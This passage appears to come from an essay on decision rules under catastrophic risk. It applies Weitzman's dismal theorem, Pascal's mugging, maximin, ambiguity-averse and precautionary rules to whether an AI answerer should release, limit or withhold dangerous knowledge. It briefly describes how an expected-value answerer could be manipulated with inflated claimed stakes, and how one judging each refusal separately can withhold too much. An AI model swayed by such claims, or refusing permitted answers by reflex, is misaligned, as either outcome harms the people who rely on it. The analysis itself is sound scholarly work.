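In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman loosely interprets as the findings of scientific and economic studies. Observations are poor evidence against a very large spread, because even a wide distribution will sometimes produce a run of moderate values. People begin with some view of how likely each spread is and update it with each observation, but a little probability remains on enormous spreads however many observations they collect.

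To predict the next outcome, they average over all possible spreads. The result is a *Student-t distribution*, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. With ten observations and a standard neutral starting assumption, the chance of a value more than three estimated standard deviations out is about 0.67 percent, five times the chance under a bell curve. At ten standard deviations it is about 8 in 10 million, compared with less than 1 in 10²³ under a bell curve. Far enough out, the probability falls as a power law. More observations or stronger prior knowledge raise the exponent, but no finite amount of either makes the tail thin.

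Finally, as outcomes get worse, their probability shrinks as a power law, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, the result implies that people should sacrifice almost everything they have today to insure against the worst outcomes.

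Weitzman did not think anyone should do that. He made the answer finite by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall, derived from the *value of a statistical life*. This is the amount of money people require to accept a small extra risk of death, divided by that risk. He put this value very roughly at 100 times a person's annual consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, this sets the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. A multiple of 1,000, which he thought might better reflect the loss of civilization, sets it at 0.1 percent. Strictly, the dismal theorem is that the expected value grows without limit as the value of a statistical life rises.

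The choice of number matters a great deal. Weitzman calculates that to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people would give up about 33 percent of their consumption if the value is 100, 83 percent if it is 1,000, and 98 percent if it is 10,000. Nobody has a good way to choose between these values. Enough evidence will bring the estimate close to the truth for any given floor, but a low enough floor will make the worst outcomes dominate again, however much evidence there is. The operators of an answerer could therefore study a risk for years and still have a decision that depends on a largely arbitrary number.

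Ordinary expected value still works well enough when the harm has a natural limit. Weitzman considers strong prior knowledge of such a limit the only legitimate way to avoid the fat-tail problem. For example, someone who asks how to open a common type of lock can do some damage with the answer, but not to the whole world. Most dangerous questions are probably of this kind.

Weitzman also lists other catastrophes that the theorem might apply to, including pandemics, biotechnology and runaway computer systems. He worried less about genetically modified crops, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and the organisms that survived are hard to outcompete. This argument is less reassuring for a pathogen designed to cause harm.

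### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who developed a leading economic model of climate change, agreed that analysts should take extreme events seriously. But in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argued that the theorem relies on two strong assumptions, that the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero and that the tail is very fat.

He showed this with a simpler model. Suppose the probability density of consumption, c, is proportional to c^k near zero, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Suppose also that the utility of consumption is proportional to −c^(1 − α), where α is people's risk aversion. Expected utility is the integral of the product of these two functions from zero, which is finite only if k + 2 − α > 0.

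With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the sum is 1, so expected utility is finite despite the fat tail. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, the sum is −0.5, and the expected loss has no limit. A fat tail alone therefore doesn't make the expected loss unlimited. Weitzman reached a more drastic result partly because he applied the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption, which makes a near-total collapse in consumption far more probable. Nordhaus applied it to consumption itself, and considers the choice between the two another important assumption.

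Nordhaus also finds the unlimited loss absurd. He imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Anyone who treats zero consumption as infinitely bad should pay this even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10 to the power of a million. He thinks it more realistic to treat zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove.

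His historical evidence is less convincing for the present problem. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated the tail exponent, which plays the same part as a in the earlier example. It was about 4.2 for all the disasters in the sample, but about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for collapses of more than 70 percent. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply, because with an exponent of 3 it would need a risk aversion of at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. But Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that economists commonly use values from 2 to 5 or even higher, and with an exponent of 2.4 the theorem would need only 3.4. The countries in the sample could also still trade with other countries or receive aid from them, which would not be possible after a global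 catastrophe.

The reply's most useful point for an answerer is that the theorem contains no policy choice. An infinite expected loss is no reason to prefer one option if every option has the same infinite loss. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids too large for any policy to stop, which may dominate the expected loss but have no bearing on what anyone should do. Similarly, if other people are about to publish a weapon design, the disasters it makes possible appear under every release option and largely cancel when the options are compared. The tail that matters contains only the disasters that releasing the answer would add. In the worked case, these appear only in the catastrophe column, where nobody else would supply the missing information.

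Nordhaus also suggests a practical test. A city could calculate how far from a fault line to build, counting only earthquakes expected at least once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for those expected at least once in 1,000 years, 10,000 years, and so on. If the recommended distance settles down, the decision does not depend on the extreme tail. If it keeps growing, for example from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, there is no best distance. In the table of capped harms, the figures settle down when a = 2 but keep growing when a = 0.5, at least until the cap stops the growth.

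Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepted that the infinity is easy to remove by limiting the loss or cutting off the tail, but argued that this leaves a large number whose size depends on exactly how it is done. In 2011, he called infinity "a side show". He also pointed out in the 2009 paper that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate model, so objecting to it only showed how much the model's conclusions depended on that choice.

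Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up fairly close. Weitzman wanted a middle way between abandoning cost-benefit analysis and using it as usual, and Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to apply it. Nordhaus has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether an expected loss must be infinite. But an operator who has to put a number on catastrophe still faces Weitzman's problem, because a finite number can be just as arbitrary.

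### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

The asteroid example shows a problem that remains even if every number is finite. If the stakes can grow without limit, a large enough outcome can outweigh everything else, however improbable it is. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies the case where someone is unsure which moral theory is right. It defines a method of combining the theories as fanatical if a theory the person thinks unlikely can dictate the choice, and as "Pascalian" if this can happen no matter how unlikely they think the theory is.

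The best-known example is *Pascal's mugging*, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Somebody threatens an enormous punishment unless the victim hands over resources. The victim is almost certain that the threat is empty, but the punishment is so large that giving in has the higher expected value. In the paper's example, an AI that cares only about paperclips gives in to a threat to remove all paperclips from the universe, even though it may put the chance that the threat is real at only 1 in 10¹².

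An answerer that followed expected value without restraint could be tricked this way into either releasing or withholding knowledge. Someone who wanted a weapon design could claim that trillions of future people would die without it. Someone who wanted to suppress a useful discovery, such as a company protecting its own product, could invent a far-fetched way for it to end the world. Neither claim would need to be believable, as long as the claimed stakes grew faster than the answerer's doubt.

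Unlimited benefits cause the same trouble as unlimited harms. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarizes an argument by the economist Robert Aumann. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, there is a prize so good that a person should trade a long and happy life for a gamble that gives that probability of winning the prize and otherwise brings immediate death. By this reasoning, an answerer could justify giving an answer that would almost certainly cause disaster because it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of bringing about paradise.

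Many decisions about dangerous answers are much less extreme than this. A threshold of 1 in 300, or even 1 in 3,100, is in the range of risks that people insure against. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call anything with a chance below 5 percent "extremely unlikely", which also describes car crashes and dying in any given year. He estimates that extremely unlikely outcomes account for about half or more of the expected loss from climate change. Calling every low-probability catastrophe a Pascal's mugging would therefore rule out many ordinary precautions. The objection is much stronger at 1 in 28 million, the threshold that came from assuming a very fat tail.

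One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit utility, so that no outcome can be more than a certain amount better or worse than the present. If no loss in the worked case can count for more than 20,000, no catastrophe can push the threshold for full release below about 1 in 610. This stops the mugger, but whoever sets the limit also chooses the smallest probability that can change the decision.

Bounding utility also has a moral drawback, because further deaths hardly count near the limit. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that anyone with bounded utility must give up the idea that an extra happy life adds the same value however many others there are. The same would apply to a limit on harm. If the deaths of a billion people come close to the limit, the deaths of the other seven billion add little to the expected loss, even though they would end humanity.

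*Evaluating the Infinite* develops an alternative that keeps utility unbounded and distinguishes between different infinite values. It can rank gambles that ordinary expected value treats as equal, such as a gamble with an infinite average payoff and a half chance of that gamble. But it does not remove fanaticism, because a tiny chance of an eternity in heaven is still worth infinitely much.

Another response is to treat probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million, as zero. This is simple, and people seem to do something like it whenever they cross a road. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. A catastrophe with a chance of 3 in a million counts in full if it is listed once, but is ignored if it is split into four equally likely routes. Small risks also add up. An answerer that gave a thousand answers, each with a chance of disaster just under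 one in a million, would run a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 without counting it. Weitzman objected that a probability should not be set to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. Cutoffs are also hard to apply to expert estimates, since the chance that the experts' reasoning is mistaken is often well above one in a million.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes a less arbitrary solution based on *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Choosing dominant options is a very weak requirement, and few risky options are dominant when considered in isolation. But people are deeply uncertain about how well the rest of the world will go. Tarsney shows that if this background uncertainty is large enough, many options with higher expected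 value become dominant, except those whose advantage depends on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs.

This approach keeps most ordinary expected-value reasoning without requiring anyone to pay the mugger, but it often leaves the choice open. When neither option dominates, an operator may follow expected value or ignore it, though they would most want guidance when the risk is a rare catastrophe. They would also have to estimate how uncertain they are about everything else, because how small a probability must be before they can ignore it depends on that uncertainty.

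### Benefits have tails too

So far, only the harms have had fat tails. In the worked case, an answer can gain at most 100, while the catastrophe loses 10,000. That limit on benefits is reasonable for a better way to run a factory, but perhaps not for a discovery that leads to a vaccine against a whole family of viruses. If releasing the knowledge might avert some other catastrophe, its benefits also have a tail.

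Suppose full release has a chance q of averting a separate catastrophe of the same size, worth 10,000, that limited release would not avert. This could happen if the researcher able to see the answer's importance was outside the vetted group. Full release then wins while 9,610p is less than 32 + 10,000q. If q is 1 in 1,000, the threshold for p rises from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 230. If q is at least as large as p, full release always wins. But if the defenders could avert the other catastrophe by themselves, limited release would gain just as much as full release, and only withholding would look worse.

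Other dangers make such benefits larger. Martin and Pindyck consider a catastrophe that would halve future consumption. If it is the only threat, people with a risk aversion of 2 would give up 33 percent of their present and future consumption to avert it. If a second catastrophe of the same kind threatens and nobody averts it, they would give up 40 percent to avert the first. The second disaster would leave them poorer, which makes whatever they can save more valuable. Martin and Pindyck apply the same method to "bonanzas", projects such as basic research that raise the chance of something very good.

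Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven real threats. With a risk aversion of 2, it would be worth giving up 16 percent of the world's consumption to prevent pandemics caused by a "mega-virus" and about 5 percent to prevent bioterrorism. With a risk aversion of 4, these become 31 and 8 percent. They describe their inputs as speculative, and the exact figures deserve little weight. But biological knowledge could help with both dangers or make both worse, so a calculation that gives a fat tail only to misuse is biased towards withholding it.

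Including both tails makes expected value fairer but less dependable. The result is then the difference between two large numbers, each depending mostly on events that have never happened, and a small change in either tail's exponent can reverse the result. Someone who believes that ruin is a special kind of loss, as Taleb and his co-authors do, would also refuse to let a chance of great benefit cancel an equal chance of ruin. Expected value reflects that distinction only if the payoffs already include it.

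The estimates also depend on one another. In the example with two catastrophes that would each halve consumption, suppose that averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption. Each seems worth averting, because people would give up as much as 40 percent to avert it. But Martin and Pindyck show that it is best to avert only one. Averting the first leaves people poorer, so giving up another 35 percent would hurt them more than averting the second would help them.

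The same thing happens with many small threats. If averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, people with a risk aversion of 2 should avert about 17 of them, even if there are many more. With a risk aversion of 4, they should avert only about 6, because each sacrifice makes the next one hurt more.

 

Withholding an answer is also a way of sacrificing something to avert a threat, in this case the good that the answer would have done. An operator who judges each answer separately can therefore withhold too many, even if every refusal looks worthwhile by itself.

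## When should the worst case decide?

Calculating expected value requires a probability of catastrophe and, when harm has a fat tail, a good estimate of the tail. An operator who trusts neither estimate could instead use *maximin*, which ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced it to decision theory in the 1940s.

In the worked case, the worst outcomes are −10,000 for full release, −350 for limited release and −300 for withholding, so the maximin choice is to withhold the answer. Limited release is only 50 points worse than withholding, and it would become the maximin choice if the leak from the vetted group did 290 points of damage instead of 350.

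No other figure in the table affects the choice. The benefit of limited release in the harmless state could be 60 or 6 million, and maximin would still favor withholding. Maximin also ignores which state each worst outcome occurs in. Withholding's worst outcome, a loss of 300, occurs in the race state, where limited release would have gained 80.

But the rule requires very little information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that people only have to rank the outcomes, without saying how much better one is than another. This helps people who agree that a pandemic is worse than a delayed vaccine but disagree about how much worse.

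They still have to list every outcome. Suppose we add a state in which other people are about to find the answer and no defence against it exists, so that the full disaster happens whatever the answerer does. All three options now have a worst outcome of −10,000, and maximin cannot separate them. (Comparing the second-worst outcomes would break the tie, again in favor of withholding.)

### Mixing the best case with the worst

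The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951 that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The decision maker gives the best outcome a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the worst outcome 1 − *w*. A weight of 0 gives maximin, and a weight of 1 considers only the best case.

Limited release then scores 80*w* − 350(1 − *w*). Withholding scores −300(1 − *w*), because its best outcome is zero. The two are equal when 130*w* = 50, so limited release is better when *w*, the weight on the best case, is above about 0.38. Full release is better than limited release only when *w* is above about 0.998.

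No experiment could show that 0.3 is a better weight than 0.5, because *w* describes a temperament. The rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst, so withholding would get the same score if the race were one bad state among a hundred harmless ones.

### The lowest expected value in a range

People who cannot agree on one probability can often agree on a range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a rule for this situation in 1989. We take a set of probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out, find each option's lowest expected value across the set, and choose the option for which that value is highest. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, notes that the rule matches ordinary expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and maximin when it contains every possible distribution.

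Suppose the harmless state again has a probability of 90 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is between 0.005 and 1 percent, the range that the middle half of forecasters gave for a large human-caused outbreak. The race state has the remaining probability.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Probability of catastrophe that produces it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full release | −6.4 | 1 percent |
| Limited release | 57.7 | 1 percent |
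| Withholding | −30.0 | 0.005 percent |

Limited release is clearly better under the worst-case rule. Both kinds of release do worst at the highest probability the operator considers credible, so the choice between them depends only on that probability. If it is below the break-even probability of about 1 in 300, the rule allows full release.

Another way to build the set is to start from a best guess and decide how far to trust it. Suppose the best guess for the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but the operator gives weight *d* to the possibility that some quite different distribution is right. The lowest expected value is then (1 − *d*) times the expected value under the best guess, plus *d* times the value of the worst outcome. By this measure, full release is best only while *d* is below about 0.23 percent, limited release is best from there up to about 65 percent, and withholding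 is best above that. A small doubt about the best guess is therefore enough to rule out full release, but withholding, the maximin choice, is best only if the operator mostly distrusts the best guess.

Whoever chooses the set of distributions still has great influence over the result, because one extreme distribution can decide it, just as the fattest tail that somebody took seriously dominated the expected loss. Critics also dispute whether disliking vague probabilities is rational. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with them that existing theories have failed to show that it is, and argues that a rational person should seek choices that are robust to the vagueness instead of trying to avoid it.

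Stewart discusses a two-step version, based on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi, that limits how much can be lost through caution. The first step keeps only the options that are best under at least one distribution in the set. The second applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to the remaining options. With the forecasters' range, the first step removes withholding, because no probability in the range makes it the best option. The second step then ranks limited release above full release.

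The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have explored the opposite order, in which people first avoid catastrophe and then maximize expected value. This order also leads to limited release if people could recover from a leak by the vetted group. If the group might leak everything, this order leads to withholding, while the two-step rule still leads to limited release.

### The objection from remote dangers

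The best-known attack on maximin is by the economist John Harsanyi. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people choosing principles of justice, without knowing their own place in society, would use maximin. Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that the rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone can have a much better job in another city but would have to fly there. The plane might crash, so under maximin they must turn the job down, however unlikely a crash is.

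The same thing can happen with a dangerous answer. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe state is one in a billion and the harmless and race states are otherwise equally likely. Limited release has an expected value of about 70 and withholding about −150. Maximin still requires withholding, which lowers the expected value by about 220 points because of a state that will almost certainly never occur.

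Defenders of maximin mostly accept this and restrict its use. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) built on Rawls to argue that the rule is reasonable when four conditions hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them: the probabilities are unknowable, or knowable only very insecurely; the decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees; the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and the outcomes under consideration are realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. Air travel fails the first condition because airlines have excellent records of how often planes crash.

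Dangerous knowledge often meets the condition about probabilities, since new discoveries have no record of misuse. But complete ignorance is rarer than it looks, and a believable upper limit on the probability of harm can be enough to compare options by expected value. In the worked case, a probability of 0.9 for the harmless state was enough by itself to give limited release a higher expected value than withholding.

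The condition about gains is much harder to meet. It fits a person who has enough to live on and little use for more, but the gains from knowledge may be other people's lives. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition instead as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that reading, a small convenience would never justify a risk of extinction. But the reading doesn't help when releasing the knowledge might also prevent another catastrophe, because then both releasing and withholding it risk an outcome of that kind.

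Full release clearly has an unacceptable outcome. Limited release does not, at least compared with withholding, since anyone who finds its worst case of −350 unacceptable can hardly be content with withholding's guaranteed minimum of −300. Rawls also required that minimum to be acceptable. Gardiner's conditions therefore support maximin's rejection of full release in the worked case, but not its preference for withholding over limited release. The conclusion about limited release would change if the vetted group could leak the whole answer.

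The requirement that outcomes be realistic is meant to exclude Pascal's muggings, in which a far-fetched threat sways a decision because its stakes are enormous. According to the philosopher Hopster, everyone who works on precaution seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Someone deciding whether to answer could ask for a mechanism: who would use the knowledge, what else they would need and how the harm would spread. A working design for a pathogen passes this test even if nobody can estimate the chance that someone would build it, but the claim that a new proof in number theory will somehow end the world fails because it includes no mechanism.

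All four conditions can hold together, perhaps for the exact steps that make a virus more transmissible, if vaccine developers have little use for them and nobody else is close to finding them. A general method for designing proteins would not meet all four, because it has so many medical uses.

Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, doubts that any such rule captures what people mean by being careful, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation, used together, do better. An operator can at least use Gardiner's conditions to know what to check before basing a decision on the worst case.

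### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for caution. Some people are pessimistic because they don't know the probabilities. Others would pay more attention to bad outcomes even if they knew every probability exactly.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, develops the second idea into a rule that still counts every outcome. One way to calculate ordinary expected value is to start with the value of the worst outcome and add each successive improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that improvement. A risk-avoidant person multiplies each improvement by a number smaller than that chance, such as its square.

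Buchak's example is a choice between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10 percent chance, while success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99 percent chance. Failure in either career is worth nothing. Music has the higher expected value, at 1 against 0.99. Squaring the chances lowers music to 0.1 but law only to about 0.98.

In the worked case, full release yields at least −10,000, with a probability of 1 − *p* of gaining another 10,040 and a probability of 0.9 of gaining a further 60. The rule squares these probabilities, so full release scores −10,000 + 10,040(1 − *p*)² + 60(0.9)². Limited release scores −350 + 410(1 − *p*)² + 20(0.1 − *p*)². Full release is better only if *p* is below about 1 in 680, compared with 1 in 300 under expected value. Withholding is better than limited release when *p* is above roughly 9 percent. The rule makes the operator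 about twice as cautious about full release, but a one-in-a-billion danger still has almost no effect.

How much extra weight to give losses is a matter of attitude, and Buchak thinks reasonable people differ widely. But she argues that when a choice affects others, we should presume each person is as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless we know otherwise. That seems fair for someone deciding whether to answer a dangerous question, since most of the people a leaked weapon would endanger never asked it. The principle also protects people who would suffer if the answer were withheld, because their losses get extra weight too.

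### What precautionary rules require

A *precautionary rule* restricts an action because serious harm is possible, before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Steve Clarke counts at least 20 versions and finds that they have little in common beyond a shared history and an interest in caution. Each version can be divided into a *harm condition* (how bad the threat must be), an *evidence condition* (how strong the evidence of that threat must be) and a *remedy* (what people must then do).

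Governments adopted one of the best-known versions of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote a stronger one, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. The declaration of the 1994 Seas at Risk conference is stricter than either.

| Rule | Harm condition | Evidence condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
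| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat without full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement | Harm to health or the environment | A threat whose causes and effects are not fully established | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponent bear the burden of proof |
| Seas at Risk declaration | A sufficiently serious worst case | Even a little doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
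| Taleb and colleagues | Systemic and irreversible ruin | A suspected risk, without near-certainty of safety | Do not take the action |

The Rio version would leave an answerer with most of its options. It rules out one bad argument, that an operator may release an answer because nobody has proved that people will misuse it. The answerer can still decide everything else by weighing harms and benefits, and Clarke describes this version as a guide to such weighing, not a replacement for it.

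Under the Wingspread Statement, whoever wants to release a dangerous answer would have to show that releasing it is safe. The statement also requires an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. Such a process makes sense for a chemical plant, but an operator cannot hold a public hearing on a dangerous answer without revealing that the answer exists, and possibly what it is.

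Some philosophers would apply precaution to beliefs instead of actions. Hans Jonas proposed giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that this leads to distorted beliefs. An answerer that exaggerated the risk in its forecast and then applied a cautious rule to that forecast would also count the same caution twice, and its operators would find it hard to tell how cautious it was.

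### Ruin as a special case

Taleb and colleagues reserve precaution, a severe remedy, for harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through the whole of humanity or the biosphere. They leave all other harm, however serious, to ordinary risk management. Their rule does not cover small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident stays local. They argue that it does cover genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and breed with wild ones.

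In one of their arguments, they measure harm as destruction added up over time, so permanent destruction is infinitely bad. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

They also argue that small risks add up when they are repeated. A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again. Taking it 10,000 times brings a 63 percent chance of ruin, and taking it 50,000 times brings a chance of over 99 percent. An answerer that handles millions of questions could easily take that many small risks.

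The argument from repetition is the better of the two, but it assumes that the risk does not shrink. If each risk were half the one before, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. The argument from infinite harm has a deeper problem, because it cannot help anyone choose if every option carries some chance of ruin. Nordhaus made the same objection in his reply to Weitzman.

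Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But their argument relies on the Earth's survival in much the same way as the collider argument that Tegmark and Bostrom criticized. There is also no comparable record for a world in which several laboratories run AI systems that might discover the same weapon.

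Novella (2014), in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, accepts a near-zero tolerance for the risk of human extinction. If an experiment could lead to cheap, clean fusion power and had a one in a trillion chance of destroying the Earth, Novella would go ahead. Novella also thinks the case against genetically modified crops gets the biology wrong, because ecosystems disrupted by invasive species usually settle into a new balance. Dangerous knowledge also varies in how far its harm could spread and whether people could recover. A flaw in one brand of lock could do only local damage. A flaw in widely used encryption could do damage everywhere, but people could probably replace the encryption. A design for a highly contagious and lethal virus comes much closer to the kind of risk that concerns Taleb and colleagues.

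Novella also objects that Taleb and colleagues leave out the risks of the alternatives, such as farming without modified crops. They had compared the argument that such crops prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison works if there are safer ways to escape poverty, and they do name other ways to reduce hunger. It works less well in the race state, where withholding knowledge leaves the defenders unprepared for an attack.

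In the worked case, their rule bars full release, because the catastrophe column contains ruin or something close to it. The rule may permit limited release, because they allow people to modify an option "so that ruin is not one of the possible outcomes", and the −350 assumes that the vetted group's leak comes late and that people can recover. If so, the operator could choose between limited release and withholding by expected value, which favored limited release with the probabilities used earlier.

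But if the −350 is the average of a 3.5 percent chance of total disaster, the rule also bars limited release. The operators would have to change what the defenders receive to make limited release permissible. For example, they could provide a repair that does not reveal the weakness, or divide the details so that no one person could leak them all.

According to *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017), Weitzman also called the dismal theorem a "generalized precautionary principle". But people applying it must still decide how much they would pay to avoid disaster.

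### Does a strong rule forbid everything?

Withholding is not a safe default if other people may find the answer first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Neil Manson make this point about strong precautionary rules in general. Clarke gives the example of a country running short of energy. Nuclear plants might have accidents, fossil fuels worsen climate change, and asking people to use less energy risks social unrest. A rule that prohibits any activity with a bad enough worst case would prohibit all three options.

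The Seas at Risk version also rules out all three options in the worked case if a loss of 300 counts as serious. Full release might cause a catastrophe, limited release might leak, and withholding might leave the defenders helpless, but the answerer must still do one of them.

According to Sunstein, people seldom notice the contradiction because they consider only some of the risks, usually those that come to mind easily. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Clarke cites an estimate that this caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of that year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four planes. An operator could make the same mistake, because people would remember an answer that helped a terrorist but might never connect a death with an answer that was withheld.

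One repair is to count only harms above some threshold. Clarke calls this a "Goldilocks strategy", because a low threshold brings back the contradiction and a high one allows the dangers that worried people. In the worked case, a threshold below 300 forbids every option. Between 300 and 350 it permits only withholding, and between 350 and 10,000 it forbids only full release. The last range is wide, so the threshold doesn't have to be precise. Clarke's objection is more serious when there is no such gap between bad outcomes and ruinous ones.

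Daniel Steel's more systematic answer requires precautions to be proportionate to the threat. This requires *consistency*, which means that a version of the rule may not recommend a precaution it would also forbid under the same standards of harm and evidence. It also requires *efficiency*, which means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

A rule that forbids anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe would forbid full release. It would allow withholding, because an attack with a loss of 300 is bad but not catastrophic. It would also allow limited release if the leak is recoverable. Limited release is then the more efficient choice, because it sacrifices fewer benefits and leaves fewer defenders unprepared.

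Now suppose a hostile group might find the weakness first and use it to cause a catastrophe. If the evidence for this is as good as the evidence that releasing the knowledge would cause one, the rule can no longer recommend withholding. The operators would have to look for another remedy, such as giving the defenders a repair. They could also demand stronger evidence for both dangers and see whether only one meets the higher standard. Steel's requirement thus prevents an operator from judging release by its worst possible result and withholding by its most likely one. But it may rule out every option. If the evidence that each option could lead to catastrophe is equally good, the operator still has to compare how likely the catastrophes are.

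### Is precaution incoherent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precaution conflicts with other principles most people accept. Stewart restates Peterson's two results so that they still hold when people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes.

One result concerns a rule under which an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and both are acceptable if they are equally likely to do so. Peterson contrasts this rule with the principle that, other things being equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely.

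For example, suppose releasing an answer to one group carries a 2 percent chance of a pandemic that kills a million people and a 1 percent chance of one that kills everybody. Releasing it to a second group carries a 1 percent chance of the smaller pandemic and a 2 percent chance of the larger. The total chance of a deadly pandemic is 3 percent in both cases, so the precautionary rule accepts either release. The other principle accepts only release to the first group, because extinction is less likely.

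A defender of precaution can avoid this problem fairly easily by dropping the part about equal chances and using severity to break ties. Stewart concedes in a footnote that some defenders might not accept that part anyway.

The other result is harder to avoid. Here the rule rejects an option only if it is *sufficiently* more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, and only if neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely or preferable to the other. Peterson argues that even this rule conflicts with the idea that people should sometimes accept a higher chance of disaster for a better chance of something good. In Stewart's version, one acceptable trade of this kind is enough to create the conflict. For example, an answer might raise the chance of curing most cancers from 10 to 90 percent, but also raise the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Anyone who finds this trade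 acceptable, and who thinks twice as likely counts as sufficiently more likely, has to give up the rule.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, defended the principle against Peterson's argument, partly by objecting that Peterson assumed people can compare fatal outcomes with other outcomes on a single scale. Steel objected that it is arbitrary to say exactly how much extra chance of an excellent outcome offsets a given extra chance of catastrophe. Stewart's version of the argument needs neither a common scale nor an exact balance, so it avoids both objections.

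This leaves something close to a plain contradiction between "never make this kind of trade" and "sometimes make it". Nobody can hold both views, but that doesn't settle which one to give up. Taleb and colleagues would reject the trade whenever the catastrophe is ruin. Most other people would probably accept it at some probability, so they need a rule that gives precaution a limited role, such as Levi's two steps or Buchak's extra weight for bad outcomes.

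### A precautionary principle for biology

The bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed a precautionary principle in 2011 for *dual-use* research in the life sciences, meaning research that people could use for good or harm. The principle applies when there is "serious and credible concern" that well-intended biological materials, technology or knowledge threaten human health and security. The scientific community then has a duty to develop and follow precautionary measures that meet the concern.

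Clarke finds this too vague to apply and considers three things it could mean. If it only means that serious risks call for serious remedies, weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way already leads to that conclusion. If it means that research must wait until scientists have met every concern, Sunstein's objection applies, because people will go on dying of diseases that the research might have cured. It could also remind scientists not to overlook misuse. Clarke asks whether they need reminding, but also cites colleagues who think they do, because scientists have traditionally denied responsibility for how others use their findings.

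The principle has some value for the operators of an answerer because it requires them to prepare safeguards once a concern is credible, without waiting for proof that somebody intends to misuse the answer. However, it gives them no way to choose between limited release, delay and withholding. Kuhlau's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, goes a little further. It argues that scientists should occasionally restrict the spread of their own findings, and proposes conditions to help them recognize when.

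## What does minimizing regret recommend?

Maximin withholds the answer in the worked case and takes no account of the benefit that this gives up. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that does. (Sinn (1980) also credits Niehans, who published on the principle in 1948.)

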